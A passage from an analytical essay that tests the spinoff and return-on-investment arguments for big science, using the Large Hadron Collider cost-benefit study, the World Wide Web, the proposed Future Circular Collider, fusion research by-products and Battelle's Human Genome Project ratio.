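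### Putting a price on the Large Hadron Collider

Supplier studies cover only one kind of benefit. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, tried to add up all the benefits they considered measurable and compare the total with the collider's cost. They counted costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025, and some benefits for longer, and converted them to 2013 values at a rate of 3 percent a year. They gave 19 uncertain quantities a range of possible values and recalculated the result 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

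The collider's average cost was €13.5 billion and its average benefit €16.4 billion, a net benefit of €2.9 billion. Benefits exceeded costs in about 90 percent of the simulation draws.

| Benefit | Value | Share of cost | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | €5.5 billion | 41% | Higher lifetime salaries of young researchers |
| Technology | €5.3 billion | 39% | Free software and suppliers' extra profits |
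| Knowledge for its own sake | €3.2 billion | 24% | What students said they would pay |
| Public interest | €2.1 billion | 16% | Time and money spent on visits, news and websites |
| Scientific papers by outsiders | €0.3 billion | 2% | Scientists' time |

Technology is the only spinoff in this list, and it covers 39 percent of the cost. The strong form of the spinoff argument therefore fails, even on figures from people who were trying to show that the collider was worthwhile. The weak form still holds, but the other benefits would have to be worth the remaining €8.2 billion.

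The largest item is training. Florio and colleagues estimated that 36,800 students and junior researchers would pass through the project by 2025. They asked 384 current and former participants how much the experience had raised or would raise their salaries. Those who already had jobs said 9.3 percent on average. The researchers added 2.5 percentage points because some participants moved into better-paid industries, then applied the total of 11.8 percent to a 40-year career, which comes to about €150,000 per person.

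They had wanted to compare former LHC students with similar people who had trained elsewhere, but most of the students had joined too recently. The 9.3 percent is therefore based on people's opinions about what would have happened otherwise, which they cannot know. CERN attracts very able students, who would probably have earned good salaries after a doctorate in another field. If the true premium were half as large, the collider's net benefit would fall from €2.9 billion to about €0.15 billion.

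The €3.2 billion for knowledge is an estimate of what taxpayers would pay just to know that the discoveries had been made, whether or not anyone used them. Economists value wilderness and endangered species in a similar way. Florio and colleagues gave 1,027 university students in Italy, France, Spain and Britain a one-page summary of the Wikipedia article on the collider, then asked them whether they would pay nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years. Seventy-three percent chose a positive amount, and the researchers assumed that the same share of all adults with a higher education would do so.

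Without this item, the collider's costs exceed its benefits by €0.3 billion. The item is the study's closest estimate of the value of the program's goal, which Weinberg had defended in 1993 without trying to price it. But the survey supports this estimate only weakly, because the students did not have to pay the €2 a year they agreed to, or choose between the collider and, say, a cancer institute. The researchers also added up the 30 annual payments without discounting them. At the 3 percent rate they used elsewhere, the item would be worth about €2.1 billion. The true figure could also be higher, because they assumed that people without a higher education would pay nothing and capped offers at €2.

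The €2.1 billion for public interest depends on measuring benefit by the time people spend. For two days of heavy news coverage, when the machine first ran in 2008 and when the Higgs boson was announced in 2012, the researchers assumed an average audience of half a billion people who each spent two minutes on the story. At €17 an hour, this is worth about €280 million a day. By the same method, news coverage of a serious accident at CERN would also have counted as a large cultural benefit.

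The least secure large item in the cost-benefit estimate may be the GEANT4 software, though training and public interest get more attention. GEANT4 simulates how particles pass through matter. Physicists wrote it for their detectors, and space agencies, companies and medical researchers also use it. It had cost about €35 million to develop by 2013. Florio and colleagues identified about fifty organisations that used it and in effect counted as a benefit what each would have spent developing an equivalent program for itself, minus what some of them had contributed. Extended to 2025, this comes to about €2.8 billion, almost the same as the collider's whole net benefit. The fifty would much more likely have shared the cost of one program, bought one or managed without. The software is a real spinoff and is probably worth more than it cost, but it is not obviously worth eighty times as much.

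The old supplier ratio appears here too, more sensibly used. The researchers assumed that each euro of high-technology orders led to three euros of extra sales, then counted only the profit on those sales, which they put at 13.1 percent. The three euros become

3 × 0.131 ≈ €0.39.

They still assumed that all the sales were new. If only a quarter were, the figure would be about 10 cents.

| Change to one assumption | Net benefit |
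|---|---|
| None | +€2.9 billion |
| Salary premium half as large | +€0.15 billion |
| No value for knowledge for its own sake | −€0.3 billion |
| GEANT4 users would have shared one substitute | about +€0.1 billion |
| A quarter of suppliers' extra sales are new | +€1.4 billion |
| Salary premium and value of knowledge both halved | −€1.5 billion |

The 90 percent probability does not cover most of these changes. It comes from varying the inputs within ranges the researchers chose, while keeping their method of valuing each benefit fixed.

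The €13.5 billion cost also leaves out the scientists' salaries, because Florio and colleagues assumed that a scientific paper is worth at least what it cost to write, so that salaries and papers cancel out. Around 10,000 scientists take part at any one time, so this assumption removes a large sum. The researchers were more cautious elsewhere. They gave no value to future uses of the discoveries, because nobody can estimate it, and left out the benefits to hospitals that use GEANT4. Their result is most useful as a list of what one has to believe for the collider to break even.

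### The World Wide Web

None of these calculations include the World Wide Web, CERN's most valuable spinoff. Castelnovo and colleagues call it "perhaps the most famous example of technological spillover from Big Science". CERN gave the Web away, so it does not show up in suppliers' sales, and Florio and colleagues could not credit it to the LHC because the Web predates the collider.

Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at CERN, proposed what became the Web in March 1989. Thousands of physicists from many countries worked on the laboratory's experiments, often for only a couple of years, and they used computers that could not easily read one another's documents. When people left, others lost track of what they had known. Berners-Lee suggested storing documents on many machines and linking them, so that a reader could go from one to the next without knowing where it was stored. By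 the end of 1990 he had a working browser and server.

Most of what the Web needed already existed. The US Defense Department had paid for the research that led to the Internet, which carries the Web's traffic. Ted Nelson had coined the word "hypertext" for linked documents in the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart had demonstrated them on a screen in 1968, and Apple had been selling a program for making them since 1987. At CERN, Tim Berners-Lee added a standard form of address for every document, a simple way to request one over the Internet and a simple language for writing one. In 1993 CERN put the software in the public domain, which probably mattered as much as the design. The University of Minnesota had just announced that it would charge some users of its Gopher system, then a serious competitor to the Web. Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular, came from a publicly funded computing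 centre in Illinois.

Something like the Web would probably have appeared within a few years without CERN, perhaps as several incompatible commercial systems. But even a short head start could be worth a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the Web is now worth €100 a year to each of five billion users, or €500 billion a year. If its whole history had happened one month later, users would by now have missed a month at today's scale, worth about €42 billion, which is three times the cost of the LHC. Even if CERN deserves only a tenth of the credit, each month by which it brought the Web forward would be worth about €4 billion. The benefit from a large enough success can therefore remain large after allowing for two of the critics' objections, that it would have happened anyway and that others share the credit.

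A single success like the Web supports only a very imprecise forecast. Suppose an advocate could list 20 comparable programs, one of which had produced something like the Web. The best estimate of the next program's chance of doing the same would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 25 percent. If a program were credited with €10 billion for such a success, the expected value would lie between about €13 million and €2.5 billion. The list would also be biased, since people think of CERN as an example because of the Web.

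In 1988 Webre looked at the history of government technology programs and concluded that the Super Collider should produce one or two major technological developments at most, "if any". He thought that outside the field of magnets it would be like "any other sophisticated consumer of computers", and no more or less likely to produce an important advance than any other major laboratory. Berners-Lee wrote his proposal for the Web five months later. The Web fits Webre's reasoning quite well, though it may seem to refute it. One of the patterns he found was that agencies had the most success with technology they needed for their own use, and Berners-Lee was solving a problem that CERN had. The problem came from its many visiting scientists and incompatible computers, which are typical of large international collaborations but have little to do with the accelerator itself. The Web is therefore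 some reason to expect useful software from such collaborations, but hardly any reason to expect more of it from a larger accelerator.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN proposes a tunnel of about 91 kilometres under France and Switzerland. The first machine would collide electrons with their antiparticles from the mid-2040s, mainly to study the Higgs boson in detail. A later one would collide protons at about seven times the energy of the LHC. Swissinfo's *Gigantic new CERN collider aims to unlock secrets of universe* puts the cost of the project at around 15 billion Swiss francs.

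The economic case for it closely resembles the one for the LHC. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) summarises a model in which the measurable benefits over the project's life exceed the costs by 35 percent, and every euro spent produces up to three euros of value for industry. The modellers regard the result as a minimum because they left out effects they could not quantify, but the benefits they counted are still uncertain. Webre found an average cost overrun of 46 percent for four American accelerators. With the same overrun and unchanged benefits, the project would return about 92 cents per euro, though suppliers' profits would presumably rise somewhat with the spending.

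Supplier benefits may also be smaller than they were for the LHC, which CERN built in an existing tunnel. Half of the construction money for the first machine would go on digging, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026). Castelnovo and colleagues found the clearest gains among firms with high-technology orders. Tunnelling firms may learn something from digging such a long tunnel, but much of their work would be ordinary civil engineering.

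Florio and colleagues assumed that the LHC's environmental costs were negligible, which is harder to assume for the proposed Future Circular Collider. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates that the collider would use about 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as one of Meta's large data centres in Iowa. The planners propose to offset some of this with by-products, such as waste heat for hospitals, greenhouses and cheese making. This would lower the real cost of running the collider, but the heat is worth no more than it would cost to heat the same buildings another way. The carbon emitted in construction would add relatively little to the cost. The report estimates these emissions at roughly 530,000 tonnes, which at an illustrative €100 a tonne would add €53 million to a bill of many billions.

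Physicists who oppose the project have mostly attacked its goal and its opportunity cost, not its economic forecasts. Pratikakis (2026) reports several of their objections in a Greek news story, *Πράσινο φως του CERN για τον αντικαταστάτη του Μεγάλου Επιταχυντή Αδρονίων (LHC)*. Some critics say that CERN is betting on particles for which there is no evidence, in order to keep its researchers funded. Some point out that the technology for the proton machine does not exist yet. Others fear that the collider would use up the field's money for decades and leave little for alternatives such as linear accelerators. This last objection is the most damaging to the economic case. Showing that benefits exceed costs by 35 percent does not answer it, because several smaller machines would also train students, place orders with suppliers and attract visitors.

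On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council endorsed the electron machine as its preferred next large project, but it is not fully funded. Swissinfo expects a final decision in 2028. Pratikakis reports that CERN's own budget would cover only about half the cost. Even with contributions from the European Union, the United States and private donors, he puts the gap at €2 billion to €3 billion. His figures assume a total of €19 billion, which appears to be the price in dollars, so the gap may be smaller. In July the particle physicist Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalled the sadness she had found at Fermilab a few years after Congress cancelled the Super Collider. The article describes the scientific case as clear but construction as "far from guaranteed". In late October WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN still faced difficult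 negotiations over a price of about €16 billion.

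## Fusion research: by-products of a goal not yet reached

Supporters of NASA and CERN could cite by-products alongside a goal the program had reached, such as the Moon landing or the discovery of the Higgs boson. Supporters of fusion research cannot yet do the same. Researchers have been trying since the 1950s to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun, but no fusion plant has supplied electricity to a grid. Fusion is therefore the closest test of how the spinoff argument works when success keeps being postponed.

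As fusion power is delayed, by-products make up a larger share of the case for the program, even if there are no more of them. Suppose fusion power would be worth $1 trillion on the day it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that is worth about $230 billion today if fusion is 30 years away, and about $54 billion if it is 60 years away. By-products that appear during the research lose much less of their value to discounting, so advocates have more reason to rely on them as the date slips.

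### Forecasts and results

Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast. Researchers therefore heat the fuel, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, to 100 million degrees or more. This turns it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which they have to keep away from the walls of the machine. The most developed device for this is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that holds the plasma in magnetic fields.

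Some early claims of controlled fusion were false. According to the journal Inference, Juan Perón announced in March 1951 that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion reactions, which he believed would end the country's energy shortages. British scientists made a similar claim for a machine called ZETA in 1958 and withdrew it within months.

Later forecasts were more cautious but also too early. In February 1979 the San Diego Reader visited one of four American groups racing to control a fusion reaction, and nearly everyone involved expected the race to be over by 1981. According to Lidsky (1983), the Department of Energy was promising fusion power early in the twenty-first century. Stacey's defence of the program, *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999), estimated the cost of fusion electricity in the middle of that century. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (2015),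 Jaeyoung Park, the president of a private fusion company, pointed out that ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, projected widespread use of tokamak power only from 2075. A first power station would come well before widespread use, so these dates are not strictly comparable, but the expected wait was no shorter in 2015 than in 1983.

The experiments have improved a great deal in the meantime. In late 2023 the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, produced 69.3 megajoules of fusion energy over six seconds, the best result for a tokamak using deuterium and tritium, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The average fusion power was 11.6 megawatts, about a third of the 35 megawatts used to heat the plasma. The machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, and a power station converting the fusion heat to electricity at 40 percent efficiency would have recovered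 less than 1 percent of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because superconducting magnets need far less power than the machine's old copper ones, but the record was still far from what a power station would need.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California uses lasers instead of magnets. In December 2022 its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules of light to a fuel pellet, which released about 3 megajoules. The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) complained that the Department of Energy, in a video, celebrated the experiment for releasing more energy than it took to start the reaction, without counting the energy that powered the lasers.

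ITER is supposed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power. In 2015 its planners expected to complete it in 2027, about a decade late. In 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034 and full operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039. Private companies give much earlier dates. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a power station in Virginia for the early 2030s. Neither company had produced net electricity when it announced its date.

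### What Congress asked for in 2015

Fusion researchers began to catalogue their by-products long before this. In *The New Charge for Non-Fusion-Energy FES Applications*, slides for the committee that advises the Department of Energy on fusion, Van Dam (2015) lists earlier publications, starting with a 1984 report on spinoffs from magnetic fusion. That report covered computers, metal forming, welding and astronomy, among other things.

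In the 2015 budget, Congress told the Department of Energy's Office of Science to report within 180 days on what fusion research had contributed to science and new technology "beyond possible applications in fusion energy". Van Dam, who presented the request for the department's fusion office, attributed it to "possible political considerations" and called it an opportunity for the field to describe its wider benefits. The department wrote to the committee that the applications would "naturally focus on the curiosity-driven research areas", such as basic plasma science and low-temperature plasma, though they could come from anywhere in the office's work.

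The committee appointed a panel of seven, led by Amy Wendt, a plasma engineer at the University of Wisconsin. The panel worked from late March to June and emailed a questionnaire to more than 1,000 people on the mailing lists of laboratories, journals and professional societies connected with fusion and plasma physics. The panel asked recipients to describe a useful development from work connected with the fusion office and its actual or likely benefits. It received 100 replies.

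| Field | Replies |
|---|---|
| Space and astrophysical plasmas | 22 |
| Low-temperature plasmas | 18 |
| High-energy-density plasmas and inertial (mainly laser) fusion | 16 |
| Magnetically confined plasmas | 14 |
| Basic plasma science | 13 |
| Fusion nuclear science | 4 |
| Other | 13 |

This is a reasonable way to collect examples, but the respondents were describing the value of their own field. The questionnaire had no question about what would have happened without the fusion office. It included one about whether the office had directly supported the work, but the panel published only the number of replies in each field, not the answers to that question.

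Wendt, Callis and colleagues (2015), in *Applications of Fusion Energy Sciences Research*, sorted spinoffs from fusion research into eleven categories, from lighting and medicine to national security and waste treatment. A cast stainless steel that Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed for fusion machines is 70 percent stronger than comparable steels and could be used in engines. High-frequency microwave sources built to heat plasmas now strengthen the signal in a technique for studying the structure of biological molecules, so experiments take days instead of months. Physicists have used Warp, a program written to simulate heavy-ion beams for fusion, to design particle accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider.

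These three are spinoffs in the strict sense. But more than half of the replies came from basic, space and low-temperature plasma science, which the fusion office also funds, though much of it does not aim at fusion power. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Science Program* (2015), a ten-year plan, describes part of this research as discovery "not expressly driven by the energy goal". Useful results from this part of the budget are what the government paid for, much as safer aircraft seats were the goal of NASA's aeronautics work, and Congress could have obtained them without building a tokamak.

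### Catapults, eggs and proton beams

The panel's main example for national security was the electromagnetic launcher that is replacing steam catapults on American aircraft carriers. It switches on a row of magnets one after another to drive the aircraft along the deck. Wendt and colleagues credit fusion research with the crucial innovation, the precise control of magnets in sequence. General Atomics built the launcher and also runs one of the country's main tokamaks, which makes the transfer plausible. The panel's vice chair, Richard Callis, worked for General Atomics and had edited its 2001 brochure on the benefits of fusion research.

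The idea of an electric catapult is older than the fusion program. Westinghouse built one for the US Navy in the mid-1940s. When the Navy took up the idea again around 2000, it paid both General Atomics and Northrop Grumman to develop a prototype, and chose General Atomics in 2004. The Navy would therefore probably have got an electromagnetic launcher without fusion research. That research may still have improved the launcher or brought it into service sooner, but the launcher is worth only what it saves or adds compared with a steam catapult.

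A method for pasteurising eggs in their shells has a similar problem. Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory worked with the Department of Agriculture to heat eggs with radio waves, as fusion researchers heat plasma. Wendt and colleagues cite an estimate that pasteurising all American shell eggs could prevent more than 110,000 cases of salmonella a year. But they write that the new method takes a fraction of the time of conventional ones, so farmers could already pasteurise eggs. Fusion research can be credited only with the cases prevented because more producers pasteurise their eggs when a faster method is available, and the total would reach 110,000 only if all of them did.

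The best medical example is a machine for treating cancer with protons. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew on their work on superconducting coils for fusion to design an accelerator about 40 times smaller than conventional ones and roughly a tenth of the price, so more hospitals can afford it. Fusion research shares the credit, however, with nuclear physicists at Michigan State University, who had been running a related type of superconducting accelerator since the early 1980s.

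The study also lists magnetic resonance imaging among the contributions of magnetically confined plasma research, without explaining the connection. Particle physicists had already claimed the scanner as a by-product of their accelerator magnets, and solid-state physicists had objected.

### Where chip etching came from

The most valuable technology in the study is the use of plasma to make computer chips. Manufacturers form the transistors and wires on a chip by covering a layer of material with a patterned mask and removing whatever the mask leaves exposed. They originally did this with liquid chemicals, which eat sideways under the mask as well as downwards. This ruins features once they are about as narrow as the layer is deep. In a plasma, an electric field drives charged particles straight down onto the chip, so the walls of each cut stay vertical.

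Plasma etching came from the chip industry. Donnelly and Kornblit (2013), in *Plasma etching*, trace it to two lines of work. At Bell Laboratories in the early 1960s, Martin Lepselter needed to remove platinum from beneath gold wiring, but the available chemicals attacked the gold much faster than the platinum, so he removed the platinum by bombarding it with charged particles. Later in the decade, Stephen Irving of Signetics, a chip maker, used an oxygen plasma to burn off the light-sensitive coating that carries the pattern. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Plasma Asher* (2022), this was the first use of plasma in chip manufacturing. Engineers then combined the two approaches, and in 1975 Texas Instruments made the first chip etched entirely without liquids. Engineers first wanted to reduce chemical waste and to etch silicon nitride, a protective layer that the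 liquids could not pattern. The ability to etch vertical walls became the main reason for using plasma only as chip features shrank.

Donnelly and Kornblit do not mention fusion in their account of these origins. Scientists were already using electrical discharges in gas to coat mirrors in the late 19th century, and Lieberman, a Berkeley engineer, describes mirror coating as the humble beginning of plasma processing. Wendt and colleagues themselves write that many basic concepts in other branches of plasma physics came from the study of low-temperature plasmas. So fusion researchers seem to have learned at least as much from this field as they contributed to it.

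Fusion research could still have improved the technology after industry invented it, which is roughly what the study claims. It credits the fusion office with helping to keep transistors shrinking through advanced plasma reactors, and scientists trained in its programs with raising output and reducing defects. The most likely route is through later machines that use microwaves in a magnetic field to make a denser plasma, since fusion researchers heat plasma in a similar way. But these machines are one of several competing designs. Donnelly and Kornblit report that manufacturers use them mainly for silicon and aluminium, and that helicon sources, a related type, are no longer in mainstream commercial machines. Trained scientists may well have contributed more, but training is a separate benefit.

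A member of the panel later gave further reason to doubt that the fusion program had done much for chip making. In *Critical Need for a National Initiative in Low Temperature Plasma Research*, Efthimion, Kaganovich and colleagues (2020) put the Department of Energy's spending on low-temperature plasma at about $4 million a year, compared with the billions industry spends on its own research. They called the current approach to applications "Edisonian", meaning trial and error, and complained that the field lacked sustained support. They wanted $100 million a year for it, though not at the expense of fusion. They were asking for money, but their complaints are hard to reconcile with the claim that the fusion program supplied the science behind chip making. At most, a small program made some useful improvements to a technology that industry already had.

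### "Unquestionably large"

Wendt and colleagues called the economic impact of these applications "unquestionably large" but explained that they could not say how large. Most of the data were 10 to 15 years old, many technologies had several sources of funding, and it was difficult to separate the fusion office's share from those of chemical engineers, NASA, particle physicists and others. Callis and Keane (2015), in a talk with the same title, said there had been no complete analysis of the economic impact. Wendt's panel also did not subtract any costs. Its study is a catalogue, like NASA's *Spinoff*, though the panel was franker about attribution.

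The panel suggested scaling the results of a 2004 German study of plasma technology to the size of the US economy. This would give a rough idea of how much plasma technology is worth to the United States, whoever developed it. To estimate fusion's contribution, an analyst would also need to know what share of that value came from fusion research.

The result depends heavily on that share. Efthimion and colleagues put annual sales of microelectronics at about $2 trillion. One thousandth of that is $2 billion, more than five times the $361 million that the government was spending on tokamaks in 2015, according to Park. One hundred-thousandth is $20 million, or about 6 percent of the tokamak budget. The study gives no basis for choosing between the two, and both are shares of sales, not of benefits.

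A proper estimate would have to assess the technologies one at a time. For etching, the analyst could ask chip engineers which improvements they took from research funded by the fusion office and how much later they would have had them otherwise, then value each delay, as Steinmueller did for communications satellites, and compare fusion's share with the cost of the research. It would be sensible to estimate returns separately for tokamaks and for the plasma science that doesn't depend on them, because a high return on that science would be little evidence of a high return on tokamaks. The analyst would also need to include technologies that failed, which a survey of successes leaves out.

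### Judging fusion by its energy

The best-known critics of fusion have paid little attention to its by-products, because they think the program should be judged by whether anybody would buy its reactor. Lidsky, an MIT nuclear engineer who had worked on fusion for about 20 years, accepted that the program might well succeed scientifically. But the deuterium-tritium reaction releases very energetic neutrons, which damage the reactor and make it radioactive. He argued that any reactor using this reaction would be large, complex, expensive and unreliable, and that even if the program produced one, "no one will want it". He wanted researchers to look instead for ways to use fuels that release few neutrons or none.

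Robert Hirsch, who ran the federal fusion program from 1972 to 1976, made a similar case in *Fusion Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He judged the tokamak by three criteria from a 1994 panel of the electric utilities' research institute, on which he had served. A fusion plant should cost less over its life than proven competitors, be simple to regulate, and be acceptable to the public. Engineers at Livermore had calculated that the core of ITER, as then designed, had more than 60 times the mass of the core of a fission reactor of comparable power, and Hirsch took mass as a rough guide to cost. He also pointed to sudden losses of control of the plasma and to the energy stored in the magnets, which in ITER equals roughly ten tons of TNT. Robots would have to do repairs because the machine would be radioactive. He concluded that the tokamak would "almost certainly be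 a commercial failure", but that other approaches might still work.

Stacey, a nuclear engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, answered both men. He argued that a reactor could be smaller than Lidsky had thought possible, and that new materials would need replacing much less often. He called Hirsch's comparison disingenuous because ITER is a first-of-its-kind experiment shared among seven partners, while the fission reactor followed half a century of practice and hundreds of earlier plants. This is a good objection to using ITER's price as a forecast. But in 1999 Stacey himself projected that fusion electricity would cost about 50 percent more than power from advanced fission reactors and twice as much as power from natural gas, before any tax on carbon. On those figures, fusion would have failed the utilities' first criterion even if the technology had worked.

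In IFPiLM's *In defense of sustained research on fusion*, a group of fusion scientists wrote that they knew of no major project failures in magnetic fusion, and that governments had funded ITER because a series of ever larger machines had succeeded. In Physics Today's *Necessary and sufficient conditions for practical fusion power*, the physicist Steven Cowley replied to Hirsch that only ITER could show within two decades that a plasma can keep itself hot through its own fusion reactions, but agreed that it would not prove fusion economical. In *“Necessary and sufficient”—and classic*, Hasegawa (2018) thought the exchange showed that nobody had made progress on the problems of tritium and radioactive waste since he raised them with the energy secretary in 1991.

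In defence of fusion research, a letter in Physics Today (1997) cited by-products such as theories of waves and turbulence, instruments for measuring magnetic fields, and better ways to make superconducting magnets. These do not answer Lidsky or Hirsch, who argued that the research would not lead to a reactor that utilities would buy, not that it had been useless. If Lidsky and Hirsch are right, the by-products and the science have to justify the whole cost. By 2015 Hirsch put the cost of ITER alone at more than $50 billion, although its partners do not have to publish what they spend.

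In *A Public Path to Building a Star on Earth*, Ford (2024) argues that government research should stay broad until fusion technology can meet society's goals. If it is unclear which design will work, supporting several improves the chance that one does. This is a better argument for breadth than the promise of by-products, because it holds even if none of the designs ever yields one.

### Companies that sell by-products first

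Private fusion companies have a more direct reason to care about by-products, since they need money before they can sell electricity. Several now sell other products. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, has made high-temperature superconducting magnets for a fusion experiment at the University of Wisconsin. Tokamak Energy in Britain has a magnet division. TAE Technologies in California has set up one business that makes neutron sources for cancer treatment and another that makes power electronics for vehicles and batteries. SHINE Technologies in Wisconsin has built its whole plan around selling other products first, starting with neutron testing and medical isotopes and treating fusion power as the last step.

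These sales avoid some of the weaknesses of a catalogue. A customer who pays for a magnet has judged that it is worth the price, and the company has to cover its costs or stop. But most of these companies are privately owned and do not have to publish what they earn from by-products, so it's easier to work out how much they would need to sell to fund their research. Commonwealth had raised nearly $3 billion from investors by August 2025. Florio and colleagues assumed that CERN's suppliers kept about 13 percent of their sales as profit. At that margin, a company would need about $23 billion of by-product sales to earn $3 billion for research. Even at a margin of 50 percent, it would need $6 billion. A company with sales on that scale would be mainly a large magnet or medical company, so investors will probably have to go on providing most of the money for the most expensive fusion projects.

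By-product sales can also say little about progress towards the goal. The compact neutron source for cancer therapy that Wendt and colleagues describe, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, produces up to 10 billion neutrons a second from deuterium and tritium. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electron volts, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the fusion power is

10¹⁰ × 2.8 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.03 watts.

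Fusion devices can supply neutrons for medical use even if they consume far more energy than they release. A company could therefore build a successful business on them without coming any closer to building a fusion power station.

Magnets are different because a tokamak with stronger magnets can be much smaller, and Ford lists the demonstration of a large high-field magnet among the advances that may speed up commercial fusion. Outside orders for magnets let a fusion company practise making the part it needs most. When the customer is another fusion project, as at Wisconsin, the money still comes from backers of fusion. An order from a hospital or a maker of scientific instruments would be better evidence of a by-product, though filling it might take engineers away from the reactor.

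## The Human Genome Project: the claim of 141 dollars for every dollar

Unlike fusion research, the Human Genome Project reached its goal. A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which in humans consists of about 3 billion pairs of chemical units called bases. The project set out to determine their order, find all the genes among them and make the results available to every researcher. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran the American part, and *Genomics and multiomics in the age of precision medicine* counts 20 participating centres in six countries. Celera Genomics, a private company, produced its own draft at the same time. The project began in 1990 and ended in 2003, ahead of schedule and under budget according to *Human Genome Project produces many benefits* (2011), published by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH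 responsible for the project.

Battelle's *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011) reports that the US government spent $3.8 billion on the project between 1988 and 2003. The review article *Personalised Medicine* gives $2.7 billion. The difference is probably mostly inflation, since people usually give the lower figure in 1991 dollars. The money paid for much besides sequencing human DNA, including maps of the genome, the genomes of other species, research on ethics, and new technology.

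The project also differs from Apollo and the particle accelerators because its purpose was better medicine. A cancer drug developed using the genome sequence is therefore not a spinoff, just as electricity would not be a spinoff of fusion research. The spinoffs are the instruments, methods and software that scientists developed to read the genome. Even these are borderline, because the project's official aims included improving data analysis tools and transferring technology to private companies.

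### The early opponents

Charles DeLisi and Robert Sinsheimer were the project's chief promoters in 1985 and 1986. *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, a participant's memoir, says the idea seemed "outlandish" at the time. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, appointed a committee to study it, with James Watson and Sydney Brenner among the members. The controversy continued in scientific journals in 1989 and 1990. Metzker writes in *Emerging Technologies in DNA Sequencing* that well-developed strategies for doing the work soon settled the dispute.

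Good strategies could address doubts about whether the project was possible, but not the objection that the money would do more good elsewhere. According to Battelle, some opponents wanted to spend the budget only on the genes that biologists already knew to carry instructions for proteins. This was an argument about opportunity cost, like Anderson's argument against the Super Collider. Federal spending on the genome was smaller, at $87 million in 1990 and $437 million in 2003, while the collider would have cost about $600 million a year.

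Battelle replies that much of the DNA outside those genes turned out to help control them. Biologists still disagree about how much of it matters, but the opponents were wrong to expect nothing of interest there. Battelle also quotes a better reply from the geneticist Eric Lander, who wrote in 2011 that searching for disease genes one candidate at a time had made slow progress, while searches of the whole genome had helped to identify about 2,850 genes behind rare inherited diseases. Lander was one of the project's leaders and so had an interest in the comparison, but it is the relevant one, because searching gene by gene is close to what the project's opponents wanted.

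### How Battelle arrived at 141

Battelle, a non-profit research institute in Ohio, has a consulting group that studies the economic impact of technology. For the genome study, it used an input-output model to trace spending through suppliers and wages. It put three kinds of activity into the model and added up the results in 2010 dollars.

| Activity | Direct output | Output including suppliers and wages |
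|---|---|---|
| The project's federal funding, 1988–2003 | $5.6 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Later federal genomics research, 2004–2010 | $7.2 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Genomics companies and drug research, 1993–2010 | $252.0 billion | $757.9 billion |
| Total | $264.8 billion | $796.3 billion |

Battelle then divided the total by the first item in the table:

$796.3 billion / $5.65 billion ≈ 141.

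Government spending on the project accounts for only about $3 of the $141. That part doesn't measure the value of sequencing the genome, because Battelle modelled the spending as a purchase of research services in general. The same method would give a 3 to 1 return for a project that spent $5.6 billion on research and sequenced nothing.

Private companies account for 95 percent of the $796 billion. Battelle compiled a list of companies that sold sequencing machines, genetic tests and similar products, and estimated their output from their number of employees. For drug companies it used research spending instead, because it could not easily tell which of their staff worked on genomics. It assumed that genomics made up 3 percent of the industry's research at first and 20 percent by 2010. A footnote dates the 3 percent share to 2004, but the figures in the study's table imply 2000. Battelle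 called these shares conservative.

The division assumes that these companies would have produced nothing without the project. Battelle supported this by asking leaders in the field where genomics would be if the project had never happened, and one answered that "the industry would not exist." The typical answers that Battelle printed contain no dates, so they do not show how long genomics would have been delayed. The companies on Battelle's list already employed 15,254 people in 1993, 41 percent as many as in 2010, although full-scale sequencing of the human genome did not start until 1999. Some of those early jobs may have depended on the project's orders for equipment, but not on the sequence itself.

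### Who paid for the study and who repeated the ratio

The Life Technologies Foundation paid for the 2011 study. Its parent company, Life Technologies, made DNA sequencing machines and so stood to gain from more public spending on genomics. In Battelle's press release, *$3.8 Billion Investment in Human Genome Project Drove $796 Billion*, Life Technologies' chief executive, Greg Lucier, called the project "clearly one of the best uses of taxpayer dollars" the government had ever made. NHGRI described the study as independent. *Investing in Innovation Pays Off* (2011), from the Washington think tank ITIF, restated the ratio as a return of 14,000 percent.

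The study appeared while Congress was considering cuts. Akst's *Billion dollar babies of the human genome* quotes the president of Research!America, an advocacy group, who hoped that elected officials would take the study into account and reconsider any plans to cut research. Francis Collins, who had helped lead the project and was by then NIH director, called it "a pretty amazing return on investment."

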